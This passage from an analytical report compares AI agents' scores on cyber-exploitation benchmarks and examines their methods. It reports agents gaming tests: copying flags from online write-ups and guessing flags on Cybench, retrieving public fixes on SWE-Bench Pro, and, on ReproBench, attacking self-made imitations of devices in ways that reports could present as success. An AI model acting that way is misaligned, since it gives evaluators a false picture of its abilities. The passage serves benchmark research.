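The nearest substitutes test different things from CyberGym. Vals AI uses newer flaws but withholds their descriptions, so even a model with no memory of either set should score lower there than on CyberGym. OpenAI's 20 recent browser flaws, on which Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, test exploitation. The direct evidence of memory comes from other suites, where Irregular found GLM-5.3 using code it had memorised and OpenAI saw Astra recall a published flaw.

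*CyberEvolver* looked for memorized answers in successful CTF runs by searching for flags that the agent submitted before it had properly explored the target, or that nothing in its earlier observations supported. Successful runs generally didn't fit either pattern. The same check is harder to apply to real software, because there is often no hidden string to remember. A model that knows a flaw from its training would still explore the program and build an input, only with fewer wrong turns.

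### Answers on the open internet

An agent with internet access can look up answers it hasn't memorized. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three of the 40 Cybench puzzles by finding write-ups online and copying the flag, and that o3 had solved one this way. GPT-5's three would add 7.5 percentage points to its score if CAISI had run each puzzle once, and less if it had averaged several runs. CAISI also found that a configuration file the agents could access contained one of the answers.

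Successful cheating was fairly rare in CAISI's records, but attempts were common. All 14 models covered by one search tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. Only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by looking up solutions. Both are newer and more capable as agents than most of the others, which is a reason to expect more lookups from 2026 models.

Answers are easier to find for public vulnerabilities than for contest puzzles. A public vulnerability normally has a patch in the project's public code history, often an advisory, and sometimes a published working attack, whereas a puzzle has a write-up only if a contestant posted one. On CyberGym, an agent that downloads the patch turns a Level 1 task into something close to Level 3, where GPT-4.1 did far better, but the score would still be reported as Level 1.

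Coding benchmarks also consist of past problems with public fixes, so they give an idea of the size of the effect. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, according to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax (2026). The model had retrieved the public fix in 63 percent of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the web and the code history, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

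Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14. If both figures come from comparable runs, the model could solve about three quarters of those tasks without help and looked up the fixes because that was easier. A record of an agent looking up an answer therefore doesn't prove that it needed to, and only a second run without access can show how much the score depended on retrieval.

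Blocking internet access makes it harder for agents to look up answers, but it also keeps them from downloading missing tools. The UK institute's open-source version of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs without access, as did two of the four setups in NVIDIA's scaffold comparison. Scores from these runs may be slightly low for agents that lacked a tool.

In tests on current software, a flaw that nobody knows about one week may be public the next, which turns a test of discovery into a test of reproducing a known bug. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains that Irregular therefore attaches each score to a dated snapshot of the targets and compares models only within a snapshot.

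### How high a CyberGym score can go

Some CyberGym failures have little to do with skill. While developing its own system, depthfirst found runs that failed because of limits in the test software, because a crash report didn't match the expected one, or because the description, the patch and the reference input disagreed. Other runs triggered a different bug from the intended one. For these reasons, the company puts the practical ceiling on scores below 100 percent and thinks the difference between 90 and 95 percent may be mostly tuning.

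depthfirst has a stake in this argument. In depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), published in August, the company launched a benchmark of its own and described CyberGym Level 1 as close to saturation.

Its claim is still plausible, since close inspection has found more faults than expected in other suites. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. CyberGym is unlikely to have as high a share of broken tasks. Its makers ran the reference input against both versions of every program, and one system has reportedly solved 97 percent of the suite, which leaves at most 47 tasks that could be impossible.

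That system belongs to the security company TrendAI. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* gives these scores for August 2026, taken from CyberGym's own leaderboard and the ranking site BenchLM:

| System | Builder | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AESIR | TrendAI | 97.0% |
| Sangfor AI | Sangfor | 93.2% |
| Whitzard | Fudan University | 91.2% |
| MDASH | Microsoft | 91.0% |
| Atlas | Wiz | 90.9% |
| DoGNAVY | DARKNAVY | 90.8% |
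| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |

The top systems are products or research projects that combine several models. Microsoft's MDASH uses one model for deep analysis, a cheaper one to check results in bulk and a third to challenge the others' findings. AESIR uses seven models from four companies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main one. The four systems that scored between 90.8 and 91.2 percent are within about six tasks of each other. That gap is well within sampling error, so the scores don't show which of the four is better.

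TrendAI, Sangfor, Microsoft and Wiz all sell security products, so a high place on this list is good advertising for them. TrendAI's own numbers don't support its claim that a better model is worth a few percentage points and a better system 50. Opus 4.6 alone scored 67 or 73.8 percent in Anthropic's two reports, so AESIR, which also used six other models, added 23 to 30 points.

AESIR's method explains much of its score. It first tries inexpensive techniques that don't use AI, such as fuzzing and altering an input that crashed a related program. According to TrendAI, these techniques alone produced about 30 percent of its roughly 1,460 solutions. That is about 440 tasks, or 29 percent of the suite, the same share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved in one attempt per task.

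AESIR's results don't show that a third of CyberGym is easy for ordinary fuzzing. Its fuzzer sometimes needed about a minute because it started from inputs already close to the right one, whereas Wang and colleagues cite research in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to expose flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects. TrendAI has a store of more than 15,500 working inputs from over 180 software projects and adds every new solution to it. AI models presumably found some of these inputs while working on other tasks, so "no AI" describes only the last step.

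The store also means that attempts don't all start from nothing, as they do for most published CyberGym scores. A system that has solved some of a project's tasks begins the rest with useful files. TrendAI says that AESIR never had the patch or the patched program while solving a task, but over 60 rounds of development the company's engineers could see which tasks still failed and change the system accordingly. The 97 percent therefore resembles a pass@k score with learning between attempts, and it isn't comparable with the 83.1 percent that Mythos Preview reached in one attempt per task. Testing AESIR on tasks kept out of development, as depthfirst did with its own system, would show how much of the lead carries over to unfamiliar software.

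This is the tuning that depthfirst warns about, but it has some use for a defender. A security company works on the same products year after year, so a store of past crashes would help it there too. The whole effort cost about $6,000 in model fees, or $4 per task, compared with $45 per task for Sonnet 4.5's 30 attempts. The $6,000 excludes staff time and whatever the company spent building its collection of inputs.

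TrendAI says the roughly 47 unsolved tasks are concentrated in a few projects with very demanding file formats. It also mentions "dead tasks" that no system can solve because part of the test setup is missing, but doesn't say how many there are. A vague description doesn't seem to make a task unsolvable, since AESIR must have solved some of the roughly 60 tasks whose descriptions probably have too little detail to locate the flaw.

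### Errors that lower scores

A faulty grader can also miss real successes. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) describes tasks in which CVE-Bench's grading program crashed or hung and the benchmark recorded a failed attack. Bulanek runs Penetrify, which sells automated security tests. He noticed the problem when his agent reported critical findings on several targets but scored nothing.

Bulanek reproduced the fault without a model. On one target, he ran the benchmark's reference attack, which passed. He then left a defunct process on the target, and the grader crashed, so the same result would have counted as a failure. Successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to leave a system in this state, so Bulanek argues that the errors fall mostly on the strongest agents.

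The mechanism is convincing, but its effect on published scores is unknown. Bulanek gives no corrected rate, and he treats 13 percent as the best published result, long after OpenAI had reported 90 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex could hardly have reached 90 percent if the grader often failed after successful attacks, unless the most affected tasks were among the six that OpenAI left out. The fault probably matters more for small companies and academic teams, which may run the public code unmodified.

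Faults in the agent system itself can also go unnoticed. TrendAI found that one or more of its models had been missing from several rounds of testing because the company had used up its quota with the provider. The system kept running and reported no error.

Filters have a much larger effect where they apply. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored near zero with its safeguards on. Trained refusals remain when the filters are off and are harder to spot, because a model that makes little effort looks much like one that lacks the ability.

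Small budgets are the most common reason for a low score, and a budget in steps can hide how small it is. In *CyberEvolver*'s tests on CVE-Bench, the Fudan researchers gave both the simple Cybench agent and T-Agent a limit of 30 steps. But a single step by T-Agent's supervisor can set a whole specialist agent to work, and T-Agent used about 30 times as many tokens. With the zero-day prompt and four attempts per task, the results were:

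| Model | Tasks solved by the simple agent, of 40 | Tasks solved by T-Agent, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 9 | 14 |

Three of the four models solved one or two more tasks when given both thirty times the tokens and a more elaborate scaffold. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest, solved five more. One model in a 40-task suite is thin evidence, but if stronger models make better use of a large token budget, tests with small budgets underestimate them the most.

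## Results on the harder suites of 2026

On CyberGym Level 1, an agent gets a description of the flaw and only has to crash the program. Real attackers usually have to find the flaw, turn the crash into control of the program, and get past its defenses. Defenders also have to write a patch that breaks nothing else. Five suites from 2026 test some of these steps, and most models did far worse on them. In spring 2026, the strongest model reproduced 83 percent of CyberGym's flaws but built working exploits for only 17 percent of the flaws in ExploitGym. By September, OpenAI had reported much higher scores on three of the five suites.

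### ExploitGym: from a crash to a working exploit

Academic researchers designed *ExploitGym*, published in May 2026. Co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped them get access to models and run some of the tests. The suite has 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs (mostly written in C or C++), 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw, but not the patch. It has to turn that input into an attack that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have.

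A secret string sits where only such an attack can reach it, and the agent must submit the string. A second AI agent, the judge, then reads the record of the run and decides whether the attack used the assigned flaw. Human experts checked 58 of these decisions. The judge agreed with the experts on all 58 when running GPT-5.5 and on 56 when running Claude Opus 4.6.

In the main test, each model made one attempt per task in a commercial coding tool, with a two-hour limit. The researchers turned off the developers' filters and the target's standard defenses, then reran the successful tasks with the defenses on.

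| Model | Working exploits, of 898 | Ordinary programs, of 520 | V8, of 185 | Linux kernel, of 193 | Successful again with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
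| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (0.8%) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.4%) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best models did about as well on V8 as on ordinary programs, although the researchers describe V8 as substantially harder. Mythos Preview exploited about 21 percent of the flaws in each group, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on V8. The models' results differed on the kernel, where GPT-5.5 exploited 11 percent of the flaws and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while no other model exploited more than one.

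Standard defenses, such as randomizing where a program's data sits in memory, stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82 percent of GPT-5.5's. These figures probably overstate the effect a little, because each rerun was a fresh attempt and an agent that succeeded once might have failed the second time even with the defenses off. The researchers did not rerun the agents with the defenses off to check this.

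Agents also broke in through flaws other than the assigned one, which did not count as success. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret string in 210 tasks but used a different flaw in 90 of them. Mythos Preview did so in 69 of its 226. CVE-Bench's grader would have accepted those attacks, and the difference would not matter to an attacker.

When the time limit was raised from two hours per task to six, Mythos Preview, the best model, kept adding exploits well past the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped adding them after about 30 minutes. All the two-hour runs together solved 190 different tasks, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239, or 27 percent of the suite.

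The highest achievable score is unknown because the researchers do not have a reference exploit for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Opus 4.7 spent only 14 minutes per task on average, often because it stopped after classifying the flaw as unexploitable. That classification was probably wrong in many cases, since other models exploited far more flaws, but may have been correct in some.

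GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task. At that price the whole suite costs about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each working exploit.

OpenAI's own scores are much higher. In June, according to The Decoder, it reported 25.95 percent for GPT-5.5 and 39.5 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.5's score corresponds to 233 of the 898 tasks, nearly twice the 120 in the researchers' test. OpenAI may have allowed more time or more attempts. Without the check on which flaw the agent used, the researchers counted 210 successes, fairly close to OpenAI's 233, so OpenAI may also have left out that check. Until OpenAI explains its method, its ExploitGym scores can't be added to the researchers' table.

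### ExploitBench and partial credit

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built *ExploitBench* from 41 V8 flaws reported in 2024 or later. They left every defense on, including V8's sandbox, which is meant to confine damage from a memory error to the engine's own region of memory. The agent receives a description and the patch but no crashing input, and it has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one command. The researchers set no limit on money or time, because either limit would penalize models with expensive or slow providers.

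ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 steps in five groups. Automatic checks decide whether the agent has reached each step, with no AI judge. For steps that involve reading memory, the grader hides a new random value each time, so an agent can't pass by printing a number it saw earlier.

If every step counts equally, an agent's score is the number of steps it reached across all the flaws, divided by 16 × 41 = 656. The next table shows the score for an agent that gets equally far on every flaw.

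| How far the agent gets on all 41 flaws | Steps reached per flaw | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the code that the patch changed | 2 | 12.5% |
| Also triggers the flaw | 5 | 31.3% |
| Also gains access to memory inside the sandbox | 9 | 56.3% |
| Also gains access to memory outside the sandbox | 14 | 87.5% |
| Also takes control and runs its own code | 16 | 100% |

An agent could therefore score 56 percent without escaping the sandbox. This partial credit is how Kimi K3 could score 32 percent in the test by UK AISI and CAISI without fully exploiting any flaw. Its score equals about 210 steps, and triggering all 41 flaws in every way the grader recognizes would give only 205. So Kimi K3 must also have gained some access to memory inside the sandbox, unless the institutes weighted the steps differently.

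Partial credit is useful for comparing models that would otherwise all score zero, but it is a poor measure of danger because the last two steps, which matter most to an attacker, make up only an eighth of the score.

The researchers ran each model three times per flaw and counted a step if any run reached it, so the results are pass@3. For each group of steps, this table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached at least one step. Nearly all models ran the patched code on nearly every flaw, so the table omits that group.

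| Model | Triggered the flaw | Access inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
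| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws, almost two thirds as many as Mythos Preview, but never escaped the sandbox. The sandbox stopped nearly every model except Mythos Preview, which usually ran its own code after escaping.

More turns would probably not have closed the gap. The weaker models stalled at many different points rather than at the 300-turn limit, and Mythos Preview typically finished its exploits between turns 110 and 200. Its results were fairly repeatable, with a median of two successes in three runs on the 18 flaws it fully exploited.

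ExploitBench also compares scaffolds. In Codex, GPT-5.5 gained access inside the sandbox on 20 flaws instead of 13, ran its own code on one, and cost $10 per run instead of $51. Reminders during the run raised GPT-5.5's count inside the sandbox by a similar amount but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. At the final step, GPT-5.5 succeeded on one more flaw when the scaffold changed, while the two models differed by 18 flaws.

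### CyberGym-E2E: finding and patching as well

*ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* specify which flaw the agent should attack. *CyberGym-E2E*, from June 2026, gives the agent only the source code and a working build. The agent must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and patch the program. The suite began with 615 flaws from open-source C and C++ projects and now has 920.

A run passes through four checks in order:

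1. The agent's input crashes the unpatched program.
2. The agent's patch stops that crash.
3. The project's own tests still pass.
4. The patch also stops the input that originally exposed the flaw on record.

A run counts as successful if it passes the third check. The fourth shows only whether the agent found the same flaw as the original discoverer. All runs in the table had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes, except those in the last row, which had no cost limit. "Patch only" is a separate, easier test in which the agent receives the crashing input and the crash report.

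| Model and scaffold | Tasks | Patch only | Crash (check 1) | Success (check 3) | Same flaw (check 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 615 | 68.9% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 615 | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
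| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 920 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 920 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 920 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code, no cost limit | 920 | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Opus 4.5 patched 82.3 percent of the flaws when it had the crashing input but succeeded in only 19.2 percent of the full tasks, so finding the flaw was the main obstacle. Its 7.6 percent on the fourth check understates its performance, because most of its successful runs fixed a different crash, and a maintainer would usually welcome either fix. The researchers warn that a few patches only block the crash where it appears and leave the underlying mistake in place.

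Sonnet 4.5 caused crashes in about twice as many tasks in Claude Code as in OpenHands. The researchers attribute this to how the two scaffolds read code. OpenHands tends to load whole files, which uses up the model's memory and budget, while Claude Code searches for the relevant lines.

The $10 limit hurt expensive models most. Over half of Opus 4.5's runs hit it, and the model's success rate rose steadily with the money available:

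| Model | $1 per task | $2 per task | $5 per task | $10 per task | No cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | not run |

Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing when its budget rose from $5 to $10, so a larger budget would not have helped it much. Opus 4.5 came last at $1 but had the highest success rate in the table without a limit, so the ranking of these models depends on the budget.

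A second attempt also helped if the agent received a summary of what had gone wrong in the first. This raised the success rate of Opus 4.5 from 34.1 to 41.2 percent without a cost limit, and that of Sonnet 4.5 from 10.6 to 15.4 percent.

### SEC-bench Pro

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can trigger flaws in very large programs without a description of the flaw. The suite has 344 tasks from V8, SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and the Linux kernel. The agent is told which source files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, and has 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 solved 58.4 percent of the tasks, with 77.4 percent on the kernel, 47.6 percent on V8 and 44.2 percent on SpiderMonkey. Opus 4.6 solved 31 percent and ran out of time on 208 tasks, while the open-weight GLM-5 solved 13 tasks. OpenAI reported 63.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 69.8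 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Lee and colleagues used an AI judge because a rule like CyberGym's, which requires a crash before the patch and none after it, would have rejected 204 of the 464 successes across all models. The rule probably rejects far fewer on CyberGym itself, whose programs are smaller and whose patched versions usually run cleanly.

### Rebuilding the vulnerable system

All the suites above give the agent a working copy of the flawed software. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (October 2025) tested agents without that help. They gave agents the source code and description of 80 web flaws and asked them to set up the application as well as attack it, within an hour and for at most $5. When setup was measured as a separate task, agents succeeded only 20 to 39 percent of the time. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude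 Sonnet 4, reproduced 22.5 percent of the flaws in three tries, and the best rate for a single try was 13.8 percent. It reproduced 63 percent of the flaws in self-contained JavaScript libraries but none of the SQL injection flaws, which require a running database.

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents even less information, only a CVE number for a flaw in a router, camera or similar device. The agents had to find the device's software online, unpack it, get it running on a different machine and trigger the flaw. Five models made three attempts at each of 30 flaws, and only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw succeeded (5.3 percent). GLM-5.2 accounted for five of those, and GPT-5.5 for one. In 45.3 percent of runs, the agent wrote its own imitation of the device and attacked that instead, and an evaluator who read only the agents' reports would have counted many of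 these runs as successes. Partial credit again makes the agents look more successful, since the models' best runs averaged 51 points out of 100.

### Which extra requirement costs most

The next table compares the same models' results under different requirements. Its exploit rows cover only ExploitGym's 520 ordinary programs. Many of the flaws in those programs came from CyberGym, so the software is similar throughout the table, though the scaffolds and budgets differ.

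| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger a described flaw (CyberGym Level 1) | 67% or 73.8% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 83.1% |
| Find and trigger any flaw (CyberGym-E2E, $10) | 39.7% | 67.9% | not run | not run |
| Find, trigger and patch any flaw (CyberGym-E2E, $10) | 37.9% | 65.9% | not run | not run |
| Turn a given crash into a working exploit (ExploitGym) | 2.3% | 7.3% | 13.7% | 20.6% |
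| The same with standard defenses on | 0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4.8% |

Agents' success rates fall most when they have to produce a working exploit. GPT-5.4 scores 72 points lower on ExploitGym than on CyberGym, even though on ExploitGym it starts with a crashing input, which is all it has to produce on CyberGym. Some of the drop is due to flaws that nobody could exploit, but Mythos Preview scored 20.6 percent on ExploitGym, so GPT-5.4 missed many flaws that could be exploited. Standard defenses reduce the number of working exploits by at least three quarters.

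GPT-5.4 scored about 11 points lower when it had to find a flaw without a description. This drop is modest, but it would be larger if only the flaw on record counted. Opus 4.6's score fell much more with a $10 limit, but without a limit it caused a crash in 66.3 percent of tasks. Requiring a patch lowered both models' scores by about two points, the smallest drop from any requirement.

Rebuilding the system may be as hard as writing an exploit. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one of ReproBench's 30 flaws in three tries, a lower rate than it achieved on ExploitGym in one try. But He and colleagues tested device software, which is unusually hard to run on another machine, and did not include Mythos Preview. An ordinary web server might be much easier for an agent to rebuild.

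### How fast the scores are rising

Scores on the harder suites have risen quickly where the same testers compared successive models. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 built 120 working exploits and GPT-5.4 built 54, with the same time limit and tool. Mythos Preview, which had extra instructions, built ten times as many as Opus 4.6, a model two months older. On CyberGym-E2E, OpenAI's models rose from 20.7 to 65.9 percent within two releases, though the task set grew in the meantime.

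The newest figures come from OpenAI, whose September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. The remaining scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra* and a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, both of which reproduce OpenAI's launch figures.

| Model | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro | ExploitBench | ExploitBench-style test on flaws from June to August 2026 |
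|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | 63.1% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | 69.8% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 85.4% | 100% | 39.0% |

OpenAI measured the highest scores without the safeguards it applies to customers. GPT-5.5-Cyber beats the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but not on SEC-bench Pro, which suggests that refusals affect requests for exploits more than requests for crashes. noze also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 22.0 percent on ExploitGym.

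On ExploitGym, OpenAI's general models gained 16 points in about five months, from GPT-5.5 in April to Astra in September. CyberGym scores rose 33 points in the six months between Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, partly because of better scaffolds. Exploit scores are therefore rising more slowly than crash scores did from a similar starting point. But if many of ExploitGym's 898 flaws can't be exploited, Astra's 42.4 percent may be closer to the highest possible score than it appears.

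ExploitBench was saturated less than four months after its release, although OpenAI had called it harder than ExploitGym because more defenses stay on and the agent gets less information. Astra's perfect score overstates its reliability against unfamiliar flaws. On the flaws from June to August, which are presumably the 20 that OpenAI collected to rule out memorization, Astra scored 61 points lower and GPT-5.6 Sol 67 points lower. Part of the drop may come from harder tasks, since OpenAI chose serious flaws for the new set. Astra still scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on them.

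## Comparison with progress on capture-the-flag benchmarks

Agents' scores on CTF puzzles and on real vulnerabilities both climbed steeply over the same two years. Faster improvement on real vulnerabilities would probably mean that agents had gained a skill that puzzles don't exercise, such as finding their way through a large program. But in the published scores, success on CTF puzzles rose at least about as fast as success at triggering crashes and attacking web applications, until the best-known puzzles had no room left for improvement. The ability to write working exploits for real flaws has recently risen faster than success on CTF puzzles or on those other tasks.

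### Odds instead of percentage points

A model that goes from 1 to 2 percent solves twice as many tasks as before. A model that goes from 98 to 99 percent fails half as many. A model that goes from 50 to 51 percent has barely changed, although all three gained one point. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, treat these cases more sensibly:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Raising a success rate from 1 to 2 percent or from 98 to 99 percent roughly doubles the odds of success, but raising it from 50 to 51 percent increases them by only 4 percent. CAISI's ability scale is also based on odds.

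Some companies report odds directly. XBOW, which sells AI-run security tests, published a chart of models' odds of finding vulnerabilities, which The Decoder reproduced in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Claude Mythos Preview's odds are about 11 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 7.5 to 1. These odds equal success rates of roughly 92 and 88 percent, which look much closer together.

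The best single-attempt score on CyberGym rose from 17.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview in under a year. The odds of success rose about 22-fold, from 0.218 to 4.92.

Odds are infinite at a 100 percent success rate, and just below that a small difference in measurement changes them a lot. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, cites a Cybench score of about 82 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 from the model's system card. A page titled *Cybench*, with outside notes on Anthropic's later system card for Mythos Preview, lists 89 percent for Opus 4.5. The seven-point gap nearly doubles the odds, from 4.6 to 8.1.

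The formula also assumes that a perfect agent would score 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts CyberGym's ceiling at 95 percent, because about 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague. With a ceiling c, the odds become p / (c − p), and at c = 95 percent they rise 30-fold from Sonnet 4 to Mythos Preview instead of 22-fold. Epoch AI suspects that the ceiling is below 95 percent, which would make the rise larger.

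### A 22-fold rise and a 1.6-fold rise

The 22-fold figure reflects different scaffolds as well as better models. Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4 in OpenHands with a limit of 100 steps. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview in its own setup and gave it a "think" tool for reasoning between steps, according to the outside notes (*Section 3*). Changing only the scaffold multiplied the odds of success on CyberGym by 2.4 in depthfirst's development tests with GPT-5, and by 2.7 to 3.6 in NVIDIA's tests with GPT-5.5. If scaffolds contributed that much between Sonnet 4 and Mythos Preview, better models would account for a six- to ninefold rise in the odds.

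CAISI's tests avoid this problem because the institute uses the same scaffold and budget for all models. Based on the scores in CAISI's December comparison, the odds of success rose 1.6-fold on CVE-Bench and 3.3-fold on Cybench between DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) and DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025). That suggests faster progress on puzzles than on real flaws, whereas the CyberGym figure seems to suggest very fast progress on real flaws.

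The figures conflict mostly because they measure different things. The CyberGym figure has no accompanying CTF score, so it can't show which kind of task improved faster. It also tracks the best model available from any developer, while CAISI's figures track one Chinese developer's models over seven months. The suites also test different skills.

CAISI's result is also uncertain. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n tasks and a success rate of p. If each suite had 40 tasks, the 95 percent range for the change in the odds of success is a factor of 0.6 to 4.1 on CVE-Bench and 1.2 to 9.5 on Cybench. The true ranges are somewhat narrower because both models faced the same tasks, but they still overlap widely.

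The difference nearly disappears when one more model is included. From R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the odds of success rose 2.8-fold on CVE-Bench and 3.3-fold on Cybench.

### The same models on Cybench and CyberGym

A better test is to follow the same models on both kinds of suite. Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from four professional contests, is the most useful CTF suite for this because it has scores going back to 2024. According to *Cybench* (2024), a page from Stanford CRFM, which built the suite, the best models at launch solved only puzzles that human teams had solved within 11 minutes. The hardest puzzle had taken a human team 24 hours and 54 minutes.

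TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities in AI models, lists the Cybench scores and release dates of the first, second and fourth models in the table. GPT-5's score comes from CAISI, and the later scores come from the outside notes and Peters. GPT-5's CyberGym score is from the run with high reasoning effort on 300 tasks.

| Model | Released | Cybench | Odds | CyberGym | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
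| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 20% | 0.25 | 11.9% | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 35% | 0.54 | 17.9% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 73.5% | 2.8 | 22.0% | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | 1.2 | 28.9% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% or 89% | 4.6 or 8.1 | 50.6% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | infinite | 67% or 73.8% | 2.0 or 2.8 |
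| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by April 2026 | 96% | 24 | 65.2% | 1.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | infinite | 83.1% | 4.9 |

Every model did better on Cybench than on CyberGym, and the gap in the odds of success widened. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, nine months later, the odds rose 18- to 32-fold on Cybench and about 8-fold on CyberGym.

Cybench's setup also changed over time. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 37 of the 40 puzzles and later models on 35, because it had trouble running the rest. Reported scores for Claude Opus 4 also differ: CAISI measured 46.9 percent, while TakeOverBench lists 38 percent. If later Claude models were tested under easier conditions than earlier ones, the table overstates the rise in Cybench scores.

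Anthropic's own tests reduce that worry for part of the period. Anthropic gave each model ten attempts at each of the 37 puzzles. The share solved at least once rose from 35.9 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.5 percent with Sonnet 4.5, a 5.8-fold increase in the odds in seven months. On CyberGym, with one attempt per task, the odds rose 3-fold between the same two models.

Other pairs of models give a similar picture. The table compares rises in odds over the same interval, whatever the suite.

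| From | To | Real-vulnerability suite | CTF suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.8-fold, CVE-Bench | 3.3-fold, Cybench |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 6.0-fold, CVE-Bench | 8.6-fold, OpenAI's CTF set |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9-fold, CyberGym | 2.3-fold, Cybench |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7-fold, CyberGym | 8.5- to 15-fold, Cybench |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7- to 2.4-fold, CyberGym | 2.2-fold, CTF-Archive-Diamond |

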